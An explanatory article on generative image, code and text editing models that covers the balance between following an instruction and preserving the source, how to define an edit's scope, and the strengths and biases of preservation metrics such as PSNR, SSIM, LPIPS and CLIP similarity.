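# Preserving the Input and Following the Instruction in Generative Editing Models

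## Generative editing and its two opposite failures

In generative editing, a machine-learning model alters an existing image, program or text by following a written instruction. A user uploads a photograph and types "make the jacket red", or pastes in a function and types "fix the bug", and the model returns a new version of the whole photograph or function. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task for images as transforming a source image and a textual instruction into an edited image. The same definition applies to code and prose if "image" is replaced with "program" or "text". The *source* is whatever the model receives to edit.

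A generative editing model must make the requested change and leave everything else as it was. The first requirement is called *instruction following* (also execution, efficacy or prompt following), and the second is called *preservation* (also consistency, locality or fidelity). Editing models fail at both, sometimes by returning the source almost unchanged and sometimes by making changes nobody requested.

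Generative editing is now very common. Google's Nano Banana models, which generate and edit images inside the Gemini chatbot, had produced more than 50 billion images by May 2026, according to Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*. That figure includes both new images and edits, but the conversations that produced them include plenty of simple retouching, such as putting product photographs on white backgrounds, recoloring clothes and changing the text on a logo.

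### How editing differs from generating and from retouching by hand

A model that generates an image from text alone can satisfy a prompt such as "a street at noon" with countless different pictures. An editing model starts with a picture that already contains most of the correct output. If a sign covers 2% of a photograph and the user wants it removed, the ideal output matches the source on roughly the other 98%. A model that returned the source unchanged would therefore get nearly every pixel right but fail to do what the user asked.

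Retouching by hand, by contrast, changes only the pixels the brush passes over. Many tools also accept a *mask*, which marks the pixels to be edited, and leave the rest alone. Photoshop's Generative Fill combines the two approaches. The user still draws the boundary of the area to edit, but a model generates the contents, with or without a text prompt. Users in *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024) valued it for touch-ups such as removing a tattoo or a power line, which otherwise take several tools and a lot of time.

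When a user gives only an instruction, the model has to infer from the words what should change and how far the change extends. The user can still impose a boundary on the edit afterwards. Ilyosbekov (2026) did this with commercial editors in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, using a mask to paste the edited region of each output onto the original photograph, which guaranteed that the pixels outside the mask stayed identical. This works when the edit belongs in a definite region. It doesn't help with an instruction like "make it evening", which should change the whole frame, or when the model failed to make the edit.

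### How an editing model produces its output

Many image editors are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea as a pair of opposite processes. One gradually corrupts a picture until only random noise remains. The other, which a neural network learns, runs from noise back to a picture, removing a little noise at each step, so that coarse structure appears early and fine detail late. A flow model treats the same journey as a smooth path and learns which way to move at each point along it. In the simplest version the path is a straight line,

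$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $z_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - z_0$ from the mixture $z_t$. To make a picture, the program starts at pure noise ($t=1$) and follows the predicted direction backwards.

For editing, the network also receives the source and the instruction at every step. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editor from Black Forest Labs used in many of the experiments in later sections, places an encoded copy of the source alongside the noisy picture so that the network can use both. The output is still generated from noise, and the basic procedure doesn't copy over the pixels that should stay the same. The model has to redraw the wall, the pavement and the passers-by, so preservation depends on how accurately it has learned to reproduce them.

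Processing every pixel takes a lot of computation, so these models usually work on a *latent*, a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses the image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this arrangement to reduce the computation needed for training and sampling. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an encoder that shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a 64-by-64 grid with 64 numbers at each point, about a twelfth as many numbers as in the original. Encoding and decoding lose some detail, so even a model that left the latent unchanged would return slightly different pixels.

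Language models edit programs and prose by generating text one short piece at a time. Unless a tool lets the model replace a single passage, it regenerates the whole document, including the paragraphs it was not asked to change. This risks altering those paragraphs, much as image editing risks altering the rest of the picture.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and usually outputs text. An editor can use one to convert the source image and the instruction into internal signals that guide image generation, as Qwen-Image-2.0 does. A vision-language model outside the editor can also serve as a *model judge*, which scores an edit based on the source image, the instruction and the output. Much of the evidence on editing relies on these scores.

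Most editors first learn from very large collections of images and captions, then go through narrower training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples, each with a source, an instruction and a finished edit, and adjust the network to bring its outputs closer to the finished edits. Reinforcement learning needs no finished edit. The model makes several attempts at one request, a formula or a model judge gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The choice of reward matters because training can degrade anything the reward leaves out. Qwen-Image-2.0 has one reward for carrying out the instruction and another for keeping unmodified regions consistent with the source. The *base model* is the editor before the extra training under study.

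### One photograph, four outputs

A street photograph shows two people outside a café in afternoon light. Beside them, a parking sign on a metal pole stands in front of a brick wall. The instruction is "remove the sign". Zang and colleagues define removal as taking out a specific object and filling the space with a consistent background, so the model has to invent some of the image, because the camera never recorded the bricks behind the sign.

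Suppose the first output looks identical to the original photograph, with the sign still there. This is *copying*, in which the model preserves the input perfectly but does not follow the instruction at all. It happens often enough that the prompt for the model judge in *SpatialReward* (2026), a project on scoring edits, warns that the two images may look identical because the edit failed. *Bootstrap Your Generator* (2026) describes a model collapsing to identity, a reference to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

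In the second output, the painted panel is gone, but the pole remains, with faint lettering showing through a gray smudge at the top. The model carried out only part of the request, which is called *under-editing*. In the extreme case, the model just copies the input. *EditReward* (2025), another scoring project, tests for under-editing with a completeness criterion, which covers whether the edit executes all parts of the instruction.

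The third output looks best at first glance. The sign and pole are gone, and the brickwork continues convincingly. But the light is warmer across the whole street, and the woman on the left has smoother skin and a slightly narrower nose. This is *over-editing*, which means changing more than the instruction asks for or requires. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this same instruction as a case where editors shift the lighting of the entire scene. The opening examples in *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include a person whom the editor beautified without being asked and an elephant that ended up in a different place.

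The fourth output is the clean edit. It removes the sign, the pole and their shadow on the pavement, and leaves everything else unchanged. The shadow wasn't in the instruction, but it would make no sense without the objects that cast it. The smallest possible change is therefore not always the right one. The right change depends on the *edit scope*, the set of changes an instruction permits, including those that necessarily follow from it. The next section covers where that scope ends.

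A single output can show both failures, even though they are opposites. A model asked to remove a pole from an image of a woman can leave the pole in place and still alter her face. Chen and colleagues therefore list unimplemented changes and unintended changes separately for each edit.

The same vocabulary applies to programs, where the boundary is often sharper. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines over-editing as a functionally correct repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In its opening example, fixing the bug requires changing one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

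### What the failures cost

People care about some parts of a picture far more than others. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), 12 people edited their own photographs. They changed the surroundings freely but would not accept edits that altered a person's identity, above all the face. Twelve people are too few to represent everyone, but the result is unlikely to surprise those who have seen an edit subtly change a relative's face. By that standard, the narrower nose in the street photograph is a much more serious error than the warmer light.

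In commercial use, an unrequested change can mislead. If a seller asks for a white background and the editor also slightly alters the shoe, the seller is advertising a shoe that does not exist. Ilyosbekov tested editors on previews of cosmetic surgery, using synthetic faces, and found that a request about the jawline could also smooth the forehead or alter the eyes. A patient would then see improvements that the operation cannot deliver. These changes occurred even though his prompts explicitly told the editors to avoid skin smoothing and beauty filters.

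Damage to a program or document is hard to see. A user who asks a model to remove a sign from a photograph can look over the rest of the image, but may not reread every entry after asking it to reorganize a long ledger. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) point out that people who delegate such work may lack the time or expertise to check it. Laban and colleagues found errors that were sparse but severe. To illustrate how a small error can do serious damage, they describe a recipe ruined by a single changed character, which turns 200 grams of butter into 800. Zhu and colleagues note that needless changes to code give reviewers more to read and risk breaking behavior that the existing tests do not cover.

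Under-editing does less harm than over-editing but wastes more effort. The user notices at once that the sign is still there and tries again. Each attempt costs money and takes time, even if nothing changes. The commercial editors in Ilyosbekov's study charged roughly four to seven cents an image in November 2026, with a median wait of 48 seconds. In Google's usage data on social and viral images, users started over with the same or nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small adjustment. Tucker-Ray and colleagues do not say why people started over, and some surely just wanted another version, so the figure is at most weak evidence of failed edits.

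Copying is also easy to mistake for quality when nobody looks at the picture. One of Ilyosbekov's editors returned near-copies for the facelift request, and those outputs scored higher on keeping the face recognizable than any rival's unmasked outputs, because hardly anything in them had changed.

### Whether curing one failure brings on the other

One obvious remedy for over-editing is to reward a model for staying close to the source, but the closest possible output is a copy. When Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to a judge's score and to pixel similarity outside the edited region in *CoCoEdit*, training ended in outputs with no visible edit. Pushing only for stronger edits also has a drawback, since in their comparison of existing models, better editing scores tended to come with worse preservation. Models can fail in either direction even without a deliberate push. *Latent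 Fusion* (2026) reports that one architecture overshot the intended change to a sky and another made it too weakly.

None of this proves that the two goals must conflict. The *CoCoEdit* training improved both when it used different weights and some further constraints. Zhu and colleagues found that simply asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible made their repairs smaller and, on average, slightly more often correct. So the first question is empirical: can one failure be reduced without increasing the other, and if so, how and by how much?

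The second question comes from older work on agents, meaning programs or robots that act in their surroundings over many steps. A robot told to fetch a box should not knock over a vase on the way, and one proposed safeguard is an *impact penalty*, which is subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. A penalty that is too small won't stop the robot from knocking over the vase, and one that is too large may keep it from moving at all. This resembles an editor returning the photograph with the sign still in it. Whether the two failures are the same problem or only look alike depends on what each system can compare its result with and what happens after it acts.

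## Which changes an instruction permits

Deciding whether an output is over-edited or under-edited requires first settling the edit scope, which few instructions state explicitly. Suppose a photograph shows a living room at dusk with a lit floor lamp in the corner, and the instruction is "remove the lamp". Removing the lamp is the *named change*. The editor must also remove the lamp's shadow, the warm patch of light on the wall and the reflection in the window. These are *necessary consequences*, because the picture would be inconsistent without them. The editor might also brighten the corner so that the room looks less gloomy. This is an *optional change*, which fits the instruction but isn't needed to fulfill it. A new pattern on the sofa would be an *unrelated change*.

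Write $D$ for the set of differences between the source and the output, $R$ for the changes the instruction requires (the named ones and their necessary consequences), and $S$ for the edit scope. The scope contains all of $R$, plus any optional changes that the wording leaves to the editor. A clean edit satisfies

$$R \subseteq D \subseteq S.$$

An output under-edits if part of $R$ is missing from $D$, and over-edits if $D$ contains anything outside $S$. An unchanged copy of the input has an empty $D$. "Remove the lamp" permits almost no other changes, so brightening the corner as well is over-editing. "Take out the lamp and make the room look inviting" would permit the brighter corner.

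$D$ alone therefore doesn't determine whether an edit is good. Turning a woman's hair gray is a good edit if the instruction was "make her look seventy", but a bad one if it was "add glasses".

### What has to change with the named object

*BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from video, classifies the traces an object leaves in a scene. These include shadows, reflections, the distortion of whatever is behind a glass object, the light from a lamp, and physical effects that don't have to touch the object, such as a change it made to a surface it moved over. Editing models often fail to remove these traces. The object-removal method in *DORS* (2026) can remove the right object from among many similar ones and still leave its shadow or reflection.

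The region the editor must change may be some distance from the object in the instruction, and the editor has to work out which shadow belongs to which object. *FreeDeshadow* (2026) isolates that skill by reversing the usual task. A user picks an object, and the system removes its shadow but leaves the object and all other shadows in place.

An instruction can also cancel a consequence. A cup normally needs something under it, but not if the user asks to "make the cup float". Necessary consequences are those that follow from the instruction in the ordinary world, unless the user asks for a world that works differently. *PhyEditBench* (2026) includes 35 cases that deliberately break physical laws, along with 238 from real videos.

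### Hard cases

"Turn day into night" permits changes to nearly every pixel because it changes the light across the scene. The buildings must still keep their windows, the parked car must stay where it is, and the people must remain the same people. Comparing pixel values won't show whether these facts about the scene were preserved. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), which includes a benchmark of 2,388 edits, makes a similar allowance for changes of artistic style. Its judge scores the consistency of unedited regions in every task except style transfer.

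"Make it look professional" raises a different difficulty because it doesn't say what to change. In *Editor's Choice*, Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) call an instruction abstract if most observers would not pick the same things to edit, or would not expect the same change to them. They measure an instruction's *editing degree of freedom* by the number of visibly different outputs that would satisfy it, which is about one for "Turn the toy green". Their model judge lists the things in the source and marks each as Change, Optional Change or Preserve before it sees the output. For a portrait, it might mark the cluttered background as Change, the collar as Optional Change and the face as Preserve. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for the judge to rationalize whatever the editor did.

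The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), and the human raters agreed with one another only moderately. The scope of a vague instruction is partly a matter of opinion, so no judge can settle it completely. On 470 abstract instructions, open-weight models tended to change too little and closed models tended to change too much.

Moving a cup across a table changes two places. The cup and its shadow appear in the new spot and vanish from the old one, where the editor has to generate the tabletop the cup was hiding. Chen and colleagues check that the object is at its destination and is still the same object, that the old place is clear, and that there is no duplicate. According to He and colleagues, the permitted region is in the output for an addition, in the source for a removal, and in both for a replacement. By the same reasoning,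 a move needs a region in both. The permitted region includes the uncovered patch but doesn't determine its contents, so many fillings are equally right.

The last case is a real failure. Given "Include a delicious cake", the editor that Chen and colleagues trained added a cake and replaced the dish that was already there. They call the instruction ambiguous, but their own rule for additions is that existing objects must remain, which is also the natural reading of "include". A cake has to hide whatever is directly behind it, but it has to replace the dish only if there is nowhere else to put it. For their training data, Chen and colleagues told the model that wrote the instructions to reject an addition if the picture lacked empty space for it. Requests from ordinary users aren't filtered this way, so some will call for additions that don't fit.

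### The default that everything else stays

These judgments are based on a default that whatever the instruction doesn't mention should stay as it was. Chen and colleagues justify this default with the causal principle of *minimal change*, under which an intervention alters only the intended attributes.

The principle comes from causal inference, where researchers describe a system as a set of variables, each computed from its causes by some rule. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the rules for the others unchanged, though their values may still change. If the brightness of the wall depends on the lamp, removing the lamp darkens the wall because that rule still holds. On this reading, an edit should include the necessary consequences of the change requested. The version about attributes sounds stricter, but in practice Chen and colleagues soften it by leaving anything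 the instruction directly implies off their list of unintended changes.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, use faces to illustrate that an edit should change the features that the edited attribute affects, but not those that are merely correlated with it in the training data. Age affects hair color, so an edit that makes someone older should also change their hair. Age does not affect gender, but an editor trained mostly on photographs of older men and younger women may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older.

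Pan and Bareinboim also prove that images and their labels do not determine the right edit, even for someone who knows which features cause which. In their toy example, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have gray hair. Given those rates, the probability that a young woman without gray hair would be gray when older could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how many of the people who go gray early are also gray later. More photographs of other people won't narrow the range. In the notation above, gray hair on an aged face belongs in $S$ but not in $R$, so the editor may add it, but a judge shouldn't insist on it. Pan and Bareinboim settle for approximations that preserve the features the user cares about, which leaves part of the decision to the user.

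There are three objections to the default. Two of them are that some edits are global and that a strict rule forbids physically necessary changes. These are good objections to "keep every other pixel", but they have little force against "keep everything that the request gives no reason to change".

A harder objection to answer is that users don't state everything they want. A seller who asks for a white background surely also wants the colored fringe around the shoe removed, and would be annoyed to have to say so. But a user can request a missing improvement in one more sentence, whereas they may not notice an unwelcome change to the shoe. This favors preserving whatever the instruction doesn't mention by default, unless the wording or the scene indicates otherwise.

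### How well editors carry out the consequences

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 everyday edits, each of which should cause a physical effect. The eight kinds of effect are shadows, reflections, refraction, light sources, deformation, causality (an object that loses its support should not hang in the air), changes to the whole scene such as nightfall, and local changes such as melting. For each edit, annotators marked the regions where the evidence should appear, and GPT-5 drafted four or five yes/no questions about them, which people then reviewed. A model judge answered the questions from the edited picture. The accuracy score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

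Each instruction came in three versions. The plain one gives only the command, the intermediate one adds a brief physical reason, and the explicit one also describes the expected result. Pu and colleagues measured preservation separately, by converting the squared pixel differences outside the edited area to decibels. A higher value means that area is closer to the source, and a drop of 10 decibels means the squared difference is ten times as large.

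| Editor | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, explicit | Preservation, plain | Preservation, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 67.1% | 76.1% | 21.7 dB | 19.6 dB |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66.2% | 72.7% | 23.0 dB | 22.8 dB |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 58.3% | 68.0% | 19.4 dB | 18.0 dB |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 48.9% | 63.3% | 24.6 dB | 21.5 dB |
| Bagel | 45.1% | 65.6% | 28.4 dB | 15.2 dB |

These models date from 2025, so current editors may well do better. The absolute scores also depend on the judge. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered the questions instead of GPT-5, GPT-Image-1.5's score on plain instructions fell from 67.1% to 56.6%, though the model still ranked first.

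The gain from explicit instructions helps show why editors fail. For GPT-Image-1.5, spelling out the result raised accuracy on causality by almost 19 points and on reflections by about one. It seems the model could often draw what happens when a support disappears but did not infer that it should. Its errors on reflections apparently had a different cause.

Preservation fell as accuracy rose, which Pu and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between physical realism and keeping the rest of the image unchanged. That explanation is plausible for Bagel, whose preservation score fell by 13 decibels, but some of the loss may be legitimate, since a correct shadow that falls outside the marked area also lowers the score. Nano Banana Pro, however, gained 6.5 points in accuracy with almost no loss in preservation.

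Edits to the whole scene show that the preservation figure can be misleading unless we also consider which changes the instruction permits. On these edits, GPT-Image-1.5 had its highest accuracy on plain instructions, 74.4%, and by far its lowest preservation, 11.3 decibels. Turning a daytime street into a night scene requires darkening the whole picture, so the low figure is no evidence of over-editing. Pu and colleagues retrained a version of FLUX.1 Kontext on edits taken from real video. Its average preservation on the same edits rose from 12.5 decibels before retraining to 40.2, while its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 44.6%. Two pictures that close look the same to most people, so many of the supposed night scenes must have been near-copies of the daytime photographs.

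### Two ways to misjudge the scope

An evaluator can penalize a change that the edit required or accept one that it didn't. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds both errors in existing model judges and traces them to different gaps in the information the judges use. Judges that focus on a picture's overall meaning miss small damage, such as altered markings on an animal. When an edit removes a signpost and its shadow, a judge given only a close-up of the pavement can't tell why it is brighter, and may penalize the change.

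The written rules for judges can cause either error. *TECCI* (2026) has the judge list every change that the instruction did not request, including changes in lighting. If taken literally, that rule counts the lamp's missing glow as a fault. *MTEdit* (2026) avoids this by treating a matching shadow or reflection as part of the scope. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, also allows for consequences by counting only visible changes that the instruction does not require.

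The judge prompt in *DLEBench* (2026) is lenient. In a worked example about removing a cat from a sofa, it says that deleting other objects by accident is not "over modification", so an editor that also removed the cushions would not get that label. Such leniency does no harm if a separate score measures the damage, as in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, where an editor that solves an equation correctly gets full marks for knowledge even if it changes the background from a forest to a city.

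Two sensible rules can conflict. The same benchmark penalizes an editor for adding a chair when the instruction only changes someone's pose to sitting, while Pu and colleagues penalize bodies that float. If the photograph has no seat, the editor can satisfy both rules by putting the person on the ground, but the user probably didn't have that in mind. Such scoring errors also affect training, because a reward that penalizes missing shadows teaches an editor to leave a shadow behind when it removes an object.

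### When the instruction is unclear

Chen and colleagues kept vague instructions out of their training data because an evaluator can't tell which changes such instructions were meant to allow. A deployed editing model still has to handle them, and it can ask the user to clarify, choose the interpretation that changes the least, or offer several outputs.

Asking works best when only the user has the missing information. In one test from *DeskCraft* (2026), an agent working in the image editor GIMP receives a product photograph and the request "make an annotated camera explainer". The agent should ask before it edits, and the user then specifies labels for the lens, the grip and the mode dial, plus a footer. The agent could not have inferred the footer from the photograph. *CLARA* (2026) does something similar for the request "clean the room". A chatbot asks what should go where and, before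 any editing starts, turns the answers into a list (books to the left shelf, pens to the top drawer) that in effect spells out $R$.

Users lose patience with questions, so a system also needs a rule for when to stop asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which deals with generating images from scratch, a model decides whether anything that could matter is still unclear and fills the remaining gaps with the most likely choice. This is easier in image editing, because the source image already supplies the most likely choice for most unspecified details.

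This argument for the smallest reading is good when the instruction names a definite change and only its extent is in doubt. It fails when the instruction names no change, because the smallest reading is then a copy of the input. The editor in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) made no visible edit in response to "look better" and "add some style". Bolder guesses don't solve this, since the same editor removed a cloud when told to "make the sky louder".

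Returning several outputs works well when the user can choose between them at a glance. If the street has two signs and the instruction is "remove the sign", the editor can return two versions, each with a different sign removed. *AmbiSteer* (2026) takes this approach to questions about pictures. One of its prompts has the model list every object the question might refer to instead of assuming one. When the choice is a matter of taste, running the editor repeatedly can supply the alternatives. Ventura and colleagues generated 2,000 images with two editors and found that abstract instructions produced more varied results than explicit ones.

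Whether a model should offer several versions or ask a question first depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the user would notice it. Several versions suit a request for a "professional" portrait, because the user can compare three in seconds and may not know what they want until they see it. For a product photograph that will go straight into a catalog, asking one question about what must not change is better than risking an image that misrepresents the product.

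## Measuring what was changed and what was kept

A preservation measure compares the output with the source, and a measure of instruction following compares the output with some description of the requested result. Engineers designed most preservation measures before generative editing existed, for jobs such as compressing or restoring photographs, where a perfect output is identical to the original. A good edit has to differ from the original, so these measures penalize even the requested changes, and much of the research on scoring edits tries to work around this problem.

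### Comparing pixels

A digital photograph usually stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. The simplest measure subtracts the source $S$ from the output $T$, number by number, and averages the squared differences. For images of height $H$ and width $W$, with $c$ running over the three colors, the *mean squared error* is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{3HW}\sum_{c,h,w}\left(S_{c,h,w}-T_{c,h,w}\right)^2 .$$

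Papers more often report the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

Higher is better. Decibels are hard to picture, but the formula is easy to run backwards. The root-mean-square error, roughly the typical difference per pixel, is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=255\times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20} .$$

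A PSNR of 19.5 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 27 gray levels out of 255, and 24.2 decibels to about 16. After Pu and colleagues retrained FLUX.1 Kontext, its preservation on whole-scene edits rose from 12.5 to 40.2 decibels, so the typical difference from the daytime photograph fell from about 60 gray levels to under 3.

The conversion from PSNR to gray levels is only approximate for published averages. In one row of results from *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), which presents a fast editing method, the average PSNR converts to about 9 gray levels, while the average MSE for the same edits converts to about 12. The logarithm in PSNR gives extra weight to near-copies, so a few outputs that barely changed can raise the average for a whole set. An exact copy has zero error and therefore infinite PSNR. The PSNR average in *One Evaluation Is Enough* would exclude it, because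 only finite values are averaged.

MSE also treats all pixels alike. Suppose an editor redraws a face that fills 1% of a photograph, changing each of its pixels by 40 gray levels, and leaves the rest untouched. The RMSE is 4 and the PSNR is 36 decibels. If another editor brightens the whole photograph by 10 gray levels, the PSNR is 28 decibels. The photograph with the wrong face therefore scores as much better preserved, even though few people would mind the brightening.

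The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares local patterns instead of single pixels. It moves a small window across both images and computes, for each pair of windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} .$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows. Brightening an image slightly and evenly hardly lowers SSIM, but smearing the mortar lines in a brick wall lowers it a lot.

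Both measures compare pixels or windows at the same position, so a small shift can make their scores much worse. If the editor redraws the whole street three pixels to the left, nobody will notice, but every edge in the picture is now in the wrong place. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) matches distinctive points in the two images and realigns the output before computing the MSE. This corrects an overall shift or stretch, but not a picture in which different objects have drifted in different directions.

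### Comparing features

Newer measures pass both images through a neural network and compare the network's internal responses, called features. *Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) does this at several layers of the network:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat\phi_l(S)_{h,w}-\hat\phi_l(T)_{h,w}\right)\right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat\phi_l$ stands for the normalized features at layer $l$ and $w_l$ for learned weights on them. Zero means no difference. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so lower is better.

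LPIPS figures from two papers are often not comparable. *One Evaluation Is Enough* computes them with a network called SqueezeNet. *AffectDelta* (2026), on changing the mood of a picture, uses AlexNet and first shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels. A face 60 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel photograph then shrinks to 15 pixels, too small to show whether the nose has changed.

Two other common measures use CLIP and DINO. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) such that a picture and its caption point in similar directions. DINO learned from pictures alone. Writing $E$ for either image network, the similarity of source and output is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

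$$\mathrm{sim}(S,T)=\frac{E(S)\cdot E(T)}{\lVert E(S)\rVert\,\lVert E(T)\rVert} .$$

Papers call the two versions CLIP-I and DINO-I. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) points out that LPIPS, unlike these two, adds up differences across positions in the picture. CLIP-I and DINO-I each reduce the whole picture to one vector. They are good for checking whether the output still shows a café on a brick street, but much worse for checking whether it is the same café.

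The two kinds of measure diverged widely in Qian and colleagues' results. Outside the edited object, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and an older editor, MagicBrush, had practically the same CLIP similarity to the source, 0.949. Their PSNR was 13.4 and 20.5 decibels, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 55 and 24 gray levels. GPT-Image-1 had redrawn a similar scene with different pixels. That may be adequate preservation for a birthday card, but not for a photograph of a product on sale.

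### Why a good edit loses points

All these measures penalize the requested change along with the unrequested ones. Suppose an editor perfectly removes a sign that covers 2% of the street photograph, changing those pixels by 80 gray levels and leaving the rest untouched. The PSNR is 27 decibels. An editor that leaves the sign in place, but changes every pixel by 3 gray levels when it encodes and decodes the picture, scores higher, at almost 39 decibels.

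Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, tested how often existing measures fail to rank a good edit first. For each instruction they compared three images: a good edit that people had checked, the source with random noise added, and a picture that a text-to-image model had made from the instruction alone. Pixel distance ranked the noisy source first in 83% of cases, CLIP-I in 87%, DINO in 98% and LPIPS in every case.

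In a similar test, *Preserve or Modify?* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that LPIPS rated the good edit above the near-copy in 9% of cases on one dataset and in none of the 1,053 cases on another. CLIP-I rated the good edit higher in 81% of those 1,053 cases, compared with 13% in the test by Li, Xu and colleagues. One group made its near-copies by adding noise, and the other applied a "negligible transformation" that apparently moved the CLIP vector more than many of the real edits did. The exact percentages therefore depend on how the near-copies are made, but LPIPS was clearly biased toward them in both tests.

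The same bias appears when researchers compare editors. According to *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), the layout measure Structure Distance favors conservative editors, and the editors that ranked first on it were those that edited least. Researchers still use whole-image measures, however. For instance, the source-consistency score in *ICE-Bench* (2025) combines average pixel difference with CLIP similarity, both computed over the entire image.

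Some benchmarks compare the output with a finished reference edit instead of the source. *SpotEdit* (2025) does this with targets that GPT-4o generated and people then corrected. This comparison can still be misleading. The reference for "remove the sign" matches the source on 98% of its pixels, so an unedited copy of the source is also close to the reference, while an editor that removes the sign and fills the space with different but equally plausible bricks loses points.

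*SpotEdit* includes some cases in which the editor must not add the object in question and should return the input unchanged. For these cases, comparing the whole output image with the input is the right measure.

### Masks

For ordinary edits, evaluators usually leave the edited region out of the comparison. Given a mask $M$ that equals 1 where the edit belongs and 0 elsewhere, they multiply both images by $1-M$ and compare the results. Removing the sign is then not penalized, because the region it occupied is zero in both images.

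In *GIE-Bench*, three models produce each mask. GPT-4 identifies the object from the instruction ("the green bus"), a detection model draws a box around it, and a segmentation model traces its outline within the box. Qian and colleagues then checked the results by hand. They kept only 1,080 of 6,000 candidate edits, because many masks were inaccurate and many instructions were ambiguous or invalid. Most masks cover less than a fifth of the picture.

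With these masks, automatic scores ranked editors much as people did. Four annotators rated outputs for 100 edits, and the rank correlation with their preservation ratings was 0.95 for masked CLIP similarity, 0.91 for PSNR, 0.88 for SSIM and 0.83 for MSE. These correlations are based on fewer than ten editors, some much better than others. They support using masked measures to rank editors, but they don't show that the measures can judge a single edit.

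Evaluators also differ in the area they use to average the background error. *One Evaluation Is Enough* blacks out the edit region in both images but divides the error by the area of the full image. If the region covers half the picture, the reported MSE is half the true background MSE, and the PSNR is 3 decibels too high. If it covers four-fifths, the PSNR is 7 decibels too high. An evaluator who converts this PSNR to gray levels will understate the damage to the background, especially when the edit region is large.

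Masks fail when they don't match the area the edit should change. Correctly removing the sign's shadow lowers the score because the shadow lies outside the mask. To allow for moved objects, Li, Xu and colleagues take the union of a mask drawn on the source and another drawn on the output. That helps with moves, but the second mask grows with whatever the editor drew. If the instruction is to add a cup and the editor adds one as wide as the table, the mask excludes everything behind the cup from the preservation score.

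An edit that changes the whole image leaves no unedited background on which to measure preservation. *One Evaluation Is Enough* computes its preservation figures on only 556 of the 700 cases in the PIE-Bench dataset, because the other 144 have no usable background under its protocol. Masked measures also ignore anything inside the mask, so if the instruction is to make a jacket red, an editor can change the collar and buttons too without lowering its preservation score.

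Measuring preservation only outside a mask does not penalize copying, because an unchanged picture is also unchanged there. In *GIE-Bench*, OneDiffusion scored best on every preservation measure but carried out only 30% of the instructions.

### Comparing the result with words

The oldest automatic measure of instruction following is CLIP similarity between the output and a caption of the desired result, such as "a street with a café and a brick wall". As *EditCLIP* (2025) notes, this measure ignores how far the output deviates from the source image. In the three-image test by Li, Xu and colleagues, the newly generated picture had the highest caption similarity in 83% of cases and the good edit in 13%.

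Caption similarity also changes very little. In *One Evaluation Is Enough*, typical values are about 30 on a 100-point scale. Doubling the strength of the edit raised caption similarity by half a point and lowered PSNR by 2.7 decibels, while starting from different random noise changed caption similarity by up to 0.23 points. An unedited copy of the source will usually score fairly well, because the caption of the desired result mostly describes things already in the source.

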